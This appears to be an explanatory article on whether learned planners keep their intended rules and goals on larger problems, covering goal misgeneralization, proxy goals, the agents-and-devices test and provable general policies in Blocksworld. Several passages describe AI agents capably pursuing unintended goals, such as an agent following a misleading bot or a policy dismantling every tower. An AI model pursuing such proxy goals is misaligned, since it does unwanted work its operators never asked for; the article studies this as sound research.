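# Do learned planners keep their rules and goals on problems larger than those they were trained on?

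## What does it mean for a planner to keep its rule and goal on a larger problem?

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. The sequence might be a route through a warehouse or the moves that solve a puzzle. Traditional planning programs search for a solution to each problem from scratch. A learned planner is a neural network trained on example problems until its outputs form a plan, whether or not it does anything like a search internally.

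Planners are usually trained on small problems, because these are easier to generate and solve, but people often want them to solve larger ones. Behaving correctly on problems larger than those in training is called size generalization, and it can fail in several ways. The network may break down, keep following a procedure that gives right answers only on small problems, or work competently towards a goal that nobody intended. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, and in some cases doesn't detect them at all.

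### Domains, instances and policies

In planning research, a *planning domain* describes a kind of problem. It lists the properties and relations used to describe any state, called predicates, and the available actions, with the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. An *instance* is a particular problem in that domain, with specific objects, a starting state and a goal.

The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a gripper moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. It needs four predicates: on(a, b), ontable(a), clear(a) (nothing is on a), and holding(a). *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) gives an instance with three blocks in a tower, b3 on b2 on b1, and the goal on(b1, b2). The gripper reaches the goal in six actions by lifting b3 and putting it on the table, doing the same with b2, then picking up b1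 and stacking it on b2.

Those six actions are a plan for that one instance. A *policy* maps the current state and goal to the next action, so it can apply to instances its designer never saw. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) defines a generalized planning problem as a set of instances from one domain, which may differ in their objects, starting states and goals. A policy is correct for the set if following it reaches a goal state in every instance. A policy that is correct for a set containing instances of every size is a *general policy*, and generalized planning is the study of how to represent and compute general policies.

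*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) distinguishes a policy that solves an instance, because every run of it ends in a goal state, from one that solves the instance optimally, at the lowest possible cost. A policy can therefore be correct in this sense, and solve every instance, while taking many unnecessary steps.

"Larger" is also ambiguous. A larger problem can have more objects, a bigger board or maze, a longer input when a network reads the problem as a string of symbols (researchers then speak of length generalization), or a plan with more actions. These quantities often grow together, but not always. Clearing a bottom block takes one removal if twenty blocks stand in ten towers of two, but nineteen if they stand in a single tower. A planner that solves problems with more objects may therefore never have needed a longer plan.

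### Lost ability and wrong goals

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the instances used in training and those met later, such as an increase in size. Two papers from 2022 distinguished two kinds of failure after a shift, and most later work uses their distinction. One of them, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. In a *capability failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible in the new situation. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

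One trained agent can show both kinds of failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and following it worked very well. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before but followed the bot and was penalized repeatedly, which is a goal failure. The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

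Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as behaviour in a new setting that fits some goal other than the intended one. They also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in that setting, a condition that Langosco and colleagues' definition lacks. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of further training, would get it to do the task well. Without this condition, an agent that could not have done the right thing anyway would count as having the wrong goal.

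One experiment, set in Monster Gridworld, varies problem size by changing the length of an episode. An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but they destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields made sense. It was then tested on 200-step episodes. Later in these episodes the monsters were often gone, but the agent still pursued shields at the expense of apples, though it collected more apples than an agent pursuing only shields would. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

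"Collect shields" was here a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one on the training instances. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. An instance is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. No number of non-distinguishing instances can give a training signal against pursuing the proxy goal perfectly.

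Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside the training distributions. This can happen when two goals have the same set of best policies throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. The proof doesn't give a probability of this happening, and neither do the experiments. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

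### Wrong rules

Some failures fit neither description. A network can keep applying a definite procedure to larger inputs and get wrong answers, without breaking down or pursuing any goal that an observer would naturally name. *Rule misgeneralization* here means that the policy follows a procedure that matches the intended one on training instances but differs from it on others. This is a working term, less settled than the other two. The closest established term is "shortcut learning", and Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut policies from the shortcut reward functions that concern research on goal misgeneralization.

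*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a small example. The task is to recognize strings made of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every binary string of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two strings fits all the training data but rejects every longer string it should accept. This rule can also be shorter to write down than the correct one, so a learner that prefers the shortest rule fitting its data may choose it.

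Trained systems can also learn a rule that matches the intended one only on problems like those in training. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports machines trained on binary addition with inputs of up to ten symbols. They gave correct sums at those lengths but scored between 72.2 and 83.2% at lengths from 41 to 500. The paper concludes that the machines had learned a different function, rather than addition with occasional mistakes. This function agreed with addition on the sums used in training and differed from it beyond them, more so in the higher bits. The paper calls it a "quus", after the philosopher Saul Kripke's invented operation that equals addition only for small numbers.

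A model that has been given the right rule in words can still lose the ability to apply it on larger problems. In an experiment from *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, had to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to assume the answer is yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. With this prompt, accuracy improved on short and moderate sequences but still collapsed on long ones. This looks like a capability failure, although falling accuracy alone can't rule out that the model had switched to some other definite rule.

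### Three policies and a tower

Blocksworld shows how all this can hide in a training set. Suppose a planner must learn to clear a block called x. Every training instance has a single tower, with x at the bottom and between one and four blocks above it. Count as one removal the lifting of a tower's top block and its placing on the table. Now compare three policies:

- *Clear-x* removes blocks from x's tower until nothing lies on x.
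- *Stop-at-four* does the same but never makes more than four removals. It needs no memory for this, since the blocks lying loose on the table show how many removals it has made.
- *Dismantle-all* removes blocks until no tower is left standing.

The three policies make exactly the same moves on the training instances, and more instances of the same kind would never distinguish them. Larger instances do distinguish them, but which policy an instance exposes depends on how it is larger.

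| Instance | Clear-x | Stop-at-four | Dismantle-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tower, up to four blocks above x (training) | x clear | x clear | x clear |
| One tower, six blocks above x | x clear after six removals | halts after four removals, with two blocks still on x | x clear after six removals |
| Three towers of four blocks, x at the bottom of one | x clear after three removals | x clear after three removals | nine removals, with x clear at some point from the third to the ninth |

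Stop-at-four fails on the taller tower, while dismantle-all looks flawless. Adding more towers reverses these results. A tester who enlarged the problem in only one of these ways would pass a policy that had not learned the task.

Stop-at-four is a case of rule misgeneralization. A capability failure on the six-block instance would look different. For example, the gripper might repeatedly lift the top block and put it back. *Coverage*, the share of test instances solved, is zero for both kinds of failure on that instance.

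Dismantle-all's behaviour fits the goal "every block on the table", which coincides with "x is clear" as long as x is at the bottom of the only tower. It also clears x in the three-tower instance, so it solves the problem under the forgiving definition, and its coverage is perfect on every row of the table. Its fault shows only if something besides the end result counts. For example, if the reward for clearing x loses a tenth of its value with each removal, clear-x earns about 0.73, while dismantle-all can earn as little as 0.39 by leaving x's tower until last. The instance is then a distinguishing one by Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, for any threshold below that gap. The fault would also show if the owner of the blocks wanted the other two towers left alone, a wish that nobody had reason to state when there was only one tower.

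### The agents-and-devices test

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to calculate which of these cases applies, using only a record of what the system did. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some systems by their mechanics and others by their aims. In the paper, a *device* is a system described directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a system described by what it optimizes. Any system can be described either way, so the method compares how probable each description makes the observed behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

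Langosco and colleagues turned this into a test for goal misgeneralization. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of states and actions in one run. They compute its probability in two ways:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and uses the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The second runs over possible devices d, which are policies that nobody has optimized for anything. The weights η are priors that set how plausible each reward function or device is before any evidence. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward on the test instances is low but p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule also gives a ranking of the goals the policy might be pursuing.

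One check of the test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares and gave equal weight to every accessible square as a possible goal. The devices were simple tables that picked a move based on the kind of cell straight ahead and the direction of the last move. The goal-misgeneralization trajectories took the shortest path to the goal's old square after the goal had moved. The capability-failure trajectories wandered at random for 50 steps, unless they crossed one memorized route, which they then followed. The test gave the goal-misgeneralization trajectories a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, and the capability-failure trajectories 0.0674. Trajectories that went to the correct goal also scored 0.9999, so the definition needs its clause about low reward to distinguish them from goal misgeneralization.

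The check shows that the formula behaves as intended on clean cases, but its trajectories came from a script, and real networks seldom behave so cleanly. Langosco and colleagues also concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large and complex environments. This limitation matters for questions about size because we would want to run the test on large instances. A grid has a few hundred possible goals, one for each square, but in Blocksworld a goal can be any achievable combination of facts about the blocks, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as blocks are added.

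The test also has no category for wrong rules. In Orseau and colleagues' trials, it classed a system that turned whenever it met a wall as a device with a probability that rounds to 1.00, and a random walk as a device with probability 0.92, even though only the first follows a rule. The test would probably put stop-at-four in the same category as a gripper moving aimlessly, unless someone had included "four loose blocks on the table" among the possible goals.

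### Different risks, and a blurred line

The distinction matters because the two failures cause different kinds of harm. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capability failure risks only accidents due to incompetence, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. In a mild example, the sphere-visiting agent scored well below zero when it followed the misleading bot, though acting at random or doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. In the tower example, stop-at-four leaves a job unfinished, while dismantle-all does more unwanted work as the world gets bigger. With n towers of h blocks each, dismantle-all makes (n − 1)(h − 1) needless removals, which is six for three towers of four and 171 for twenty towers of ten.

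The remedies differ as well. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a planner with two learned parts, one that predicts each action's outcome and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better prediction should reduce capability failures. But if the scoring is biased, better prediction can make the planner reach the wrong outcomes more reliably.

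Incompetence can still be harmful. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split language models' errors into bias, which stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. In the models they measured, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and industrial accidents can be very bad. Their split is useful, but it doesn't isolate wrong goals, because any mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias. All of stop-at-four's error is bias, and so is the error of an agent that always gets stuck in the same corner.

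When behaviour is the only evidence, it is hard to tell a wrong rule from a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked dialogues in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. It also did well with one unknown or three, but given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The researchers describe this as a misgeneralized goal, to query the user at least once before answering. The rule "always begin with a question" also fits the dialogues, and nothing in the transcripts favours either description.

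Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Part of their case is that the same behavior can fit goals of different granularity. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition to the goal that the observations so far do not test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem for language models. An observer can at least start from reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, but a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain.

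The position seems better than that for planners in small, fully specified domains. An experimenter who suspects dismantle-all can build the three-tower instance and see what the planner does. But the experimenter cannot rule out every other goal that would produce the same behaviour on all the instances tried so far. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent in new environments, under the favourable assumption that a model of the world guides what the agent does.

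A learned planner also need not contain an explicit goal. For example, dismantle-all fits in one line of code that takes a top block off its stack and puts it on the table if any block lies on another. That line contains neither x nor the end state it reliably brings about. Shah and colleagues' definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue one, and Langosco and colleagues' test uses only trajectories. Whether a particular trained network represents its goals internally is a separate question that requires examining the network.

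## Can one policy solve a planning problem at every size?

In some planning domains, one policy can solve problems of every size, and a short proof shows why. One such policy is clear-x from the tower example, which removes blocks until nothing lies on x. The proof needs an exact definition of solving a whole class of instances, and a way to write down a policy without naming particular blocks.

### What it means to solve a class

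Let Q be a class of instances from one domain, such as all the Blocksworld problems in which some block x must end up clear. Q can be infinite. A policy for Q can't consist of instructions like "pick up b3", because another instance may have no block b3. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) therefore describes a policy by the transitions it allows in each instance, where a *transition* is a pair of states (s, s′) such that some action turns s into s′. The policy forbids all other transitions.

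A trajectory is *compatible* with the policy if it begins in the instance's starting state and takes only transitions the policy allows. It is *maximal* if it reaches a goal state, stops in a state where the policy allows no transition, or goes on forever without reaching a goal. The policy *solves* Q if every maximal compatible trajectory in every instance of Q reaches a goal state.

The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A policy may allow several transitions from the same state, and it solves Q only if the planner reaches the goal whichever one it takes.

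In *Learning General Policies From Examples*, Bonet and Geffner (2025) split the definition into three conditions that are easier to check. A policy is *closed* if it allows at least one transition from every unsolved state it can reach. It is *safe* if it never reaches a dead end, meaning a state from which no plan leads to the goal. It is *acyclic* if it cannot run forever. A policy solves Q exactly when it meets all three conditions in every instance.

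### Two rules for clearing a block

A *feature* is a function that gives a value for any state of any instance in the domain. Clearing a block x takes two features. H is true when the gripper holds a block, and n is the number of blocks above x. n might be 3 in one instance and 300 in another, but its definition stays the same.

A policy rule has the form C → E, where C is a condition on the features and E says how they must change. Conditions can only test whether a numerical feature is zero or positive. Effects can require it to rise (n↑) or fall (n↓), and any feature that E leaves out must keep its value. Two rules are enough for the goal "x is clear and the gripper is empty":

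1. {¬H, n > 0} → {H, n↓}
2. {H} → {¬H}

The first rule applies when the gripper is empty and something lies above x. It allows any action that fills the gripper and lowers n, so the gripper must pick up a block from above x. The second rule applies when the gripper holds a block. It allows any action that empties the gripper and leaves n unchanged, so the block can go on the table or on another tower, but not back above x.

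Suppose x has three blocks above it, with a at the bottom, then b, then c. Next to them stands a second tower, with d on e. One compatible trajectory runs as follows, with H written as 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Action | Rule | n | H | 2n + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| pick up c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| put c on the table | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| pick up b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| put b on d | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
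| pick up a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| put a on the table | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules never allow the gripper to pick up d, because that would fill the gripper without lowering n. They therefore avoid the wasted work of dismantle-all, the policy from the same example that takes every tower apart.

The last column is the *value function* V = 2n + H, which *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) gives for this task. A value function assigns a number to each state, and a planner can use it as a policy by always moving to the successor state with the lowest number. The optimal value function, V*, gives the length of the shortest plan from each state.

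### Why the rules work at every size

Francès and colleagues prove a policy correct by showing that it never gets stuck and that some measure falls at every step. The proof for the two rules above follows.

If the gripper holds a block in a non-goal state, it can always put that block on the table. This empties the gripper and leaves n unchanged, so rule 2 allows it. If the gripper is empty in a non-goal state, at least one block must still be on x, so the gripper can lift the top block of that tower. This lowers n, so rule 1 allows it. The policy is therefore closed. It is also safe, because Blocksworld has no dead ends.

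Pairs ⟨n, H⟩ can be ordered by n first, and by H only when n is equal. Rule 1 lowers n, and Rule 2 keeps n the same and lowers H from 1 to 0, so every step lowers the pair. Because n and H are whole numbers that can't go below zero, the pair can't keep falling forever. The trajectory therefore has to stop, and it can only stop at a goal, however many blocks there are.

The value function, 2n + H, gives the exact length of the plan. Each step lowers it by one, so the policy takes 2n + H actions, or 2,000 for a thousand blocks above x. No plan can be shorter, because no action can lower the total by more than one. Lifting a block lowers 2n by at most two but raises H by one, and putting a block down lowers H by at most one.

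Small changes to the rules can invalidate the proof. In an introductory example, Francès and colleagues give the second rule the extra condition n > 0. This policy isn't closed, because it halts with the last block still in the gripper, when n is already zero and neither rule applies. Bonet and Geffner describe another faulty version, in which the second rule allows n to change in any way. That policy isn't acyclic, because the gripper can repeatedly lift a block and put it back above x.

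### Learning rules from small instances

People can write rules like these by hand for simple domains, but Francès and colleagues built a system, D2L, that finds both the features and the rules from small instances, without being given example plans.

D2L first generates a large pool of candidate features. It builds them from the domain's predicates using a description logic, a simple formal language for defining classes of objects. From "on", the logic can form "somewhere above", then "the objects somewhere above x". The number of objects in that class is the feature n. The number of objects in the gripper is always zero or one, which gives the true-or-false feature H. Other features measure distances, such as the number of steps from a robot to the nearest reward. Classes can also refer to the goal, as in "objects that are not at their goal locations". The pool contains the features whose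 complexity, meaning the size of their definition, is within a fixed limit.

The second step lists every state that the training instances can reach and every transition between them. D2L then hands a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false assignments meeting a set of constraints, a joint problem: choose some features from the pool and label transitions as good or bad. The main constraints are these:

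- Every unsolved state has at least one good transition.
- Each good transition lowers a number attached to the state. That number must lie between the length of the shortest plan and twice that length.
- No good transition leads into a dead end.
- The chosen features can tell goal states from other states.
- If the chosen features can't tell two transitions apart, both are good or both are bad.

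The last constraint makes the labels depend only on the features, which turns a list of labelled transitions into a policy. The solver picks the solution whose features have the lowest total complexity. D2L then derives the rules from the good transitions.

D2L needed only one instance, with five blocks, to learn a policy for clearing a block. The instance had 1,161 transitions, the pool held 532 features, and the run took six seconds. The policy has three rules and adds a third feature, "x is clear", to H and n, because those two can't separate goals from other states in the encoding used. Delivery, in which a truck carries packages one at a time across a grid to a target cell, took the most computation of the nine domains. Its full set of constraints numbered about 38 million. D2L adds many of them only when a trial solution breaks them, so the solver's last round used about 23.5 million,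 and the run took 51 minutes.

D2L also learned a policy for full Blocksworld, where the goal is a complete arrangement of the blocks. Its training instances had only five blocks. The policy moves misplaced blocks to the table and builds the target towers from the bottom up. It solved 100 test instances with 10 to 30 blocks, and Francès and colleagues proved it correct for any number of blocks.

### What the training guarantee leaves open

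The general guarantee covers only the training instances and their variants, meaning the same instances started from any other reachable state that isn't a dead end. If the solver finds a solution, the policy solves all of these, and if the pool contains features for a policy that does so, the solver will find one. To cover larger instances, Francès and colleagues wrote a separate argument for each domain, with its own decreasing measure, after they had seen the learned rules.

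Dismantle-all, one of the three policies from the tower example, fails on the training data. The state space of a single five-block instance includes a state with one block on x and a separate tower of three. Clearing x from that state takes one action at best, so the second constraint requires the policy to reach a goal within two actions. Dismantle-all can take five if it leaves x's tower until last.

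Stop-at-four, which halts once four loose blocks lie on the table, passes. With only five blocks, four loose ones mean that nothing is left on x, so the policy never halts too early in any of the states. But the rule language excludes it, because a condition can test whether a count is zero but can't compare it with four. The language's designers built in that restriction, and a neural network doesn't have it by default.

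Bonet and Geffner report that when methods of this kind relax the preference for simple features, or drop some of the constraints, the resulting policies do not generalize well outside the training set. Preferring simple features gives a reason to expect the right rule but does not guarantee it, because a simpler wrong rule may also fit the training instances.

Francès and colleagues therefore had to choose their training instances. In domains without dead ends, where all instances of one size have the same structure, they only had to choose a size large enough to avoid overfitting and small enough for every state to be listed. Other domains, such as Spanner, needed more care. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners that it needs to tighten nuts at the far end. Each spanner works once, and leaving a needed one behind makes the problem unsolvable. They trained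 D2L on three instances with the spanners in different places, so that the examples covered enough different situations.

Under stronger assumptions, a theorem does cover problems outside the training set. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studies MOOSE, a planner that learns rules from plans for one goal fact at a time. The theorem assumes that a planner can achieve the goal facts one after another in any order, using any shortest plan for each, and that none of these plans exceeds some fixed length. Under those conditions, some finite training set is enough for MOOSE to solve every test problem, however many objects it has. This is because problems with one goal fact and a bounded plan length come in only finitely many kinds, ignoring the names of the objects, so a finite set of rules can cover them.

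However, the proof's bound on the size of that training set grows exponentially with the size of the domain description. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) proves a similar result, with a bound that grows exponentially with the plan length C and with the number of objects an action can involve.

The assumptions also exclude some simple problems. The task of clearing a block has a single goal fact, but the plan gets longer as the tower gets taller, so no fixed C works for all instances. Chen and colleagues ran the procedure on 38 domains from planning competitions to see how often goals can be handled one at a time. In 13 of them, every plan it returned was valid.

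### From whole state spaces to single plans

Listing every reachable state soon becomes impossible, since a Blocksworld instance with ten blocks already has millions. The method that Bonet and Geffner published in 2025 avoids this by starting from a plan that an ordinary planner has found for one training instance. It treats the transitions in that plan as good, then looks for a simple set of features that separates them from any known bad ones and distinguishes goals from other states. These features give a first policy, which the method runs on the instance.

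If the policy reaches a state where no rule applies, the planner generates a transition from that state, and the method adds it to the list of good transitions. If the policy enters a dead end, the method adds the last transition to the list of bad ones. It then learns the policy again from the extended lists, and repeats this until the policy solves the instance. Next, it tests the policy on the rest of the training set and uses any instance the policy fails on to extend the lists further.

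Without the full state space, the method can't check for loops directly, so it relies on the form of the rules. Some features can change in only one direction, such as n, which only falls in the two rules for clearing a block. A feature like H goes up and down, but no rule that leaves n unchanged raises it. Since n can fall only finitely many times, H can change only finitely many times too. If the method can order all the features so that each one stops changing once those before it have stopped, the policy must terminate.

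The guarantee that a learned policy will not loop extends to larger instances, because it depends only on the rules and not on the number of objects. The guarantees that the policy is closed and safe do not extend, because the method checks these conditions only by running the policy on the training set. On a larger instance, the policy may therefore get stuck or enter a dead end.

Bonet and Geffner tested the method on 34 domains. In 20, it found a policy that solved the whole training set, and in 14 of those it needed the plan from only one instance. For the task of clearing a block, seven transitions from one plan were enough to produce a policy with two features and two rules. For full Blocksworld, the training set had five instances with ten blocks each. The method processed only 129 states but took more than three and a half hours.

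It failed in the other 14 domains. Three runs exceeded the 12-hour limit. In the remaining 11, the policy needed a transition that changed no feature in the pool, so no rule could describe it. Bonet and Geffner think a higher complexity limit would probably not help in most of these cases, because the grammar cannot express the missing features. Graph neural networks share this limit on expressiveness, as discussed in a later section.

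Policies that solved the whole training set did not always solve larger problems. Bonet and Geffner tested 14 of the learned policies on much larger instances, and let a limited search take over wherever a policy gave no usable next step. Ten policies solved every instance without the search. The full Blocksworld policy solved all 30 instances with 20 to 45 blocks, but needed the search in places. Two policies for versions of the 8-puzzle, in which tiles slide on a 3 × 3 board, solved all of their tests on boards up to 6 × 6. They needed the search only on some boards with sides of four or more, so their rules were incomplete only above the training size. In Childsnack, a domain about preparing and serving sandwiches, the policy solved only 41.7% of the larger instances even with the search.

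In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones to target squares, the method solved its training set without finding a general policy. It needed 15 features and 50 rules for eight 7 × 7 boards with one stone each, and Bonet and Geffner call the policy highly overfitted. A better learner might not do much better, since *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* counts Sokoban among the domains where a nearly perfect compact policy is hard or impossible to learn.

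### Shortest plans and general policies

The policy for full Blocksworld solves every instance, but it can waste moves. If block a belongs on c, and c is clear and already in place, one move is enough, but a policy that first puts every misplaced block on the table uses two. Avoiding all such waste requires finding a shortest plan, which is NP-hard in Blocksworld, a result that Ståhlberg and colleagues credit to Gupta and Nau (1992). In practice, this means nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the number of blocks grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

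A general policy for Blocksworld cannot be both optimal and quick to run unless P = NP. Blocksworld plans never need more than about two moves per block, so a policy that chose each move quickly and always followed a shortest plan would produce shortest plans quickly, and finding shortest plans is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues describe such domains as easy to solve and hard to optimise. Many familiar domains are like this, including simplified forms of package delivery and lift control.

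Shortest plans are easy to compute for small instances, so a learner can be trained on optimal plans for five blocks even though no quick rule produces optimal plans at every size. A learner that must match those examples exactly may have to use patterns that hold only in small instances. This is why D2L accepts plans up to twice the shortest length.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, tested the effect directly. They trained graph neural networks, which keep a vector for each object and can therefore accept any number of objects, to compute a value function V. One version of the training penalized any departure from

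V(s) = 1 + min V(s′),

where the minimum is over the successors s′ of s. Only the optimal value function satisfies this equation in every state, once goal states have value zero. The other version required only

V(s) ≥ 1 + min V(s′),

which means that some successor must have a value lower by at least one. Both versions also penalized values below the length of the shortest plan or above twice that length.

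For example, when the task is to clear a block, the function 3n + H overstates the distance to the goal, so it does not satisfy the equation. But it does satisfy the inequality, and a planner that follows it makes the same moves as one that follows 2n + H.

In Blocksworld, the networks were trained on instances with 4 to 7 blocks and tested on instances with 9 to 17. The policy trained with the inequality solved all 20 test instances, and its plans were only about 4% longer than the shortest ones on the 13 instances where an optimal planner finished in time. The policy trained with the equation solved none. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages between cities, switching from the inequality to the equation reduced the number of instances solved from 17 of 28 to 1, even when the planner avoided states it had already visited.

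The effect varied by domain. Optimal planning is also NP-hard in Miconic, the lift domain, yet with the same precaution against revisiting states, policies from both kinds of training solved all 120 test instances. In Reward, where an agent collects items on a grid with obstacles, policies trained with the equation solved 12 of 15 instances, against 11 for the others. NP-hardness implies that exact optimality must fail at some size, but it isn't enough to predict that size or how badly a policy trained for optimality will do.

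Later results from the same group make the conflict look less severe. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) trained networks to choose the next state directly, with a penalty of one for each action, so this training also favoured short plans. In Blocksworld, a policy again trained on instances with four to seven blocks solved all 23 test instances, which had up to 17 blocks. On the 16 where an optimal planner finished, the policy's plans totalled 478 steps, against a minimum of 476. A second policy solved all 26 instances of a version with several target towers and up to 20 blocks.

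These results don't contradict the hardness of the problem, since a policy can be almost optimal on moderate instances and still fall short on others. They suggest that performance depends heavily on what the network has to represent. The network must compute the exact distance to the goal to satisfy the equation, but it only has to rank the available successors to act well. Ståhlberg and colleagues note that a policy is often easier to express than a value function with a given set of features.

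Even where short paths are easy to find, a planner's solutions can mislead a learner. *PG3* (Yang, Silver and colleagues, 2022) describes a domain called Forest, where an agent must avoid water but can walk on a marked trail or across the dirt. Rocks sometimes block the trail, and the agent can climb over them. The policy "follow the trail and climb any rock" solves every instance. But a planner's routes often cut across the dirt, so a learner that scores candidate policies by their agreement with those routes gives this policy a poor score. *PG3* instead has the planner count only the steps that depart from the candidate policy as it searches for a plan. The plans then follow the policy wherever it works, and the score counts only the places where the planner had to depart from it.

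## How large must training examples be to settle which rule is learned?

A planner may have seen the right answer to every problem up to some size N and still have no evidence about larger ones. For any rule, there is another that gives the same answers up to size N and the opposite answers beyond it. For example, the stop-at-four policy matches clear-x when a tower has up to four blocks above x, but fails when it has five or more. Many rules can fit the same answers even when the problems are tiny. There are 15 binary strings of up to three symbols, counting the empty string. Knowing the correct yes-or-no label for all 15 still leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to label the 16 strings of length four.

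A learner therefore can't identify the intended rule from data alone. It must also restrict the rules it considers or prefer some over others. D2L, the system that learned Blocksworld policies from five-block instances, did both. How large the training examples must be, given such a restriction, has been worked out mainly for strings, so "size" here means the length of an input string.

### Learning in the limit

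The oldest result is E. Mark Gold's, from 1967. Here, a rule is a computable function that outputs yes or no for every string, and some program can list all the candidate rules. The learner receives the correct label for every string up to length N and returns the first rule in the list that fits them.

If the true rule is in the list, only finitely many rules come before it. Each earlier rule that differs from the true one gives a wrong answer on some string. Once N is large enough to include one such string for each of these rules, the learner has discarded them all and always returns the true rule from then on. Gold called this *identification in the limit*.

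The theorem covers a huge range of rules, including everything that a finite-precision transformer can compute. But it gives no value for N, and the learner has no way to detect when it has reached N. Suppose the list of rules is clear-x, stop-at-one, stop-at-two and so on. If the true rule is stop-at-100, the learner will return clear-x until its training data include a tower with 101 blocks above x. Until then, the data are exactly what they would be if clear-x were the true rule.

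Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define a stronger requirement using a measure of each rule's complexity, such as the length of its shortest description. A class of rules has *non-asymptotic length generalization* if there is a computable function N(c) such that some learner recovers every rule of complexity at most c from the labels of all strings up to length N(c). Anyone who knows an upper bound on the correct rule's complexity can then compute, before training, how long the examples must be.

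The training strings need to be just long enough that any two different rules of complexity at most c disagree on at least one of them. With shorter strings, two of these rules fit the same training set, so no learner can be sure of returning the true one. With strings of that length, a learner that always picks the simplest rule fitting the data, which Chen, Ma and Li call the Minimum-Complexity Interpolator, will return the true rule, because the data exclude every other rule that is as simple or simpler.

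### A bound for finite automata

The bound for finite automata is the easiest to work through. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. For automata with at most c states, strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough to settle which rule is learned.

This follows from a standard argument that groups the states of two different automata, at most 2c in total, by which strings are accepted from each state. The empty string separates accepting states from rejecting ones, which gives two groups. Each time the maximum string length grows by one symbol, at least one group must split, or no further increase will split any. There can be at most 2c groups, so the splitting ends after at most 2c − 2 symbols.

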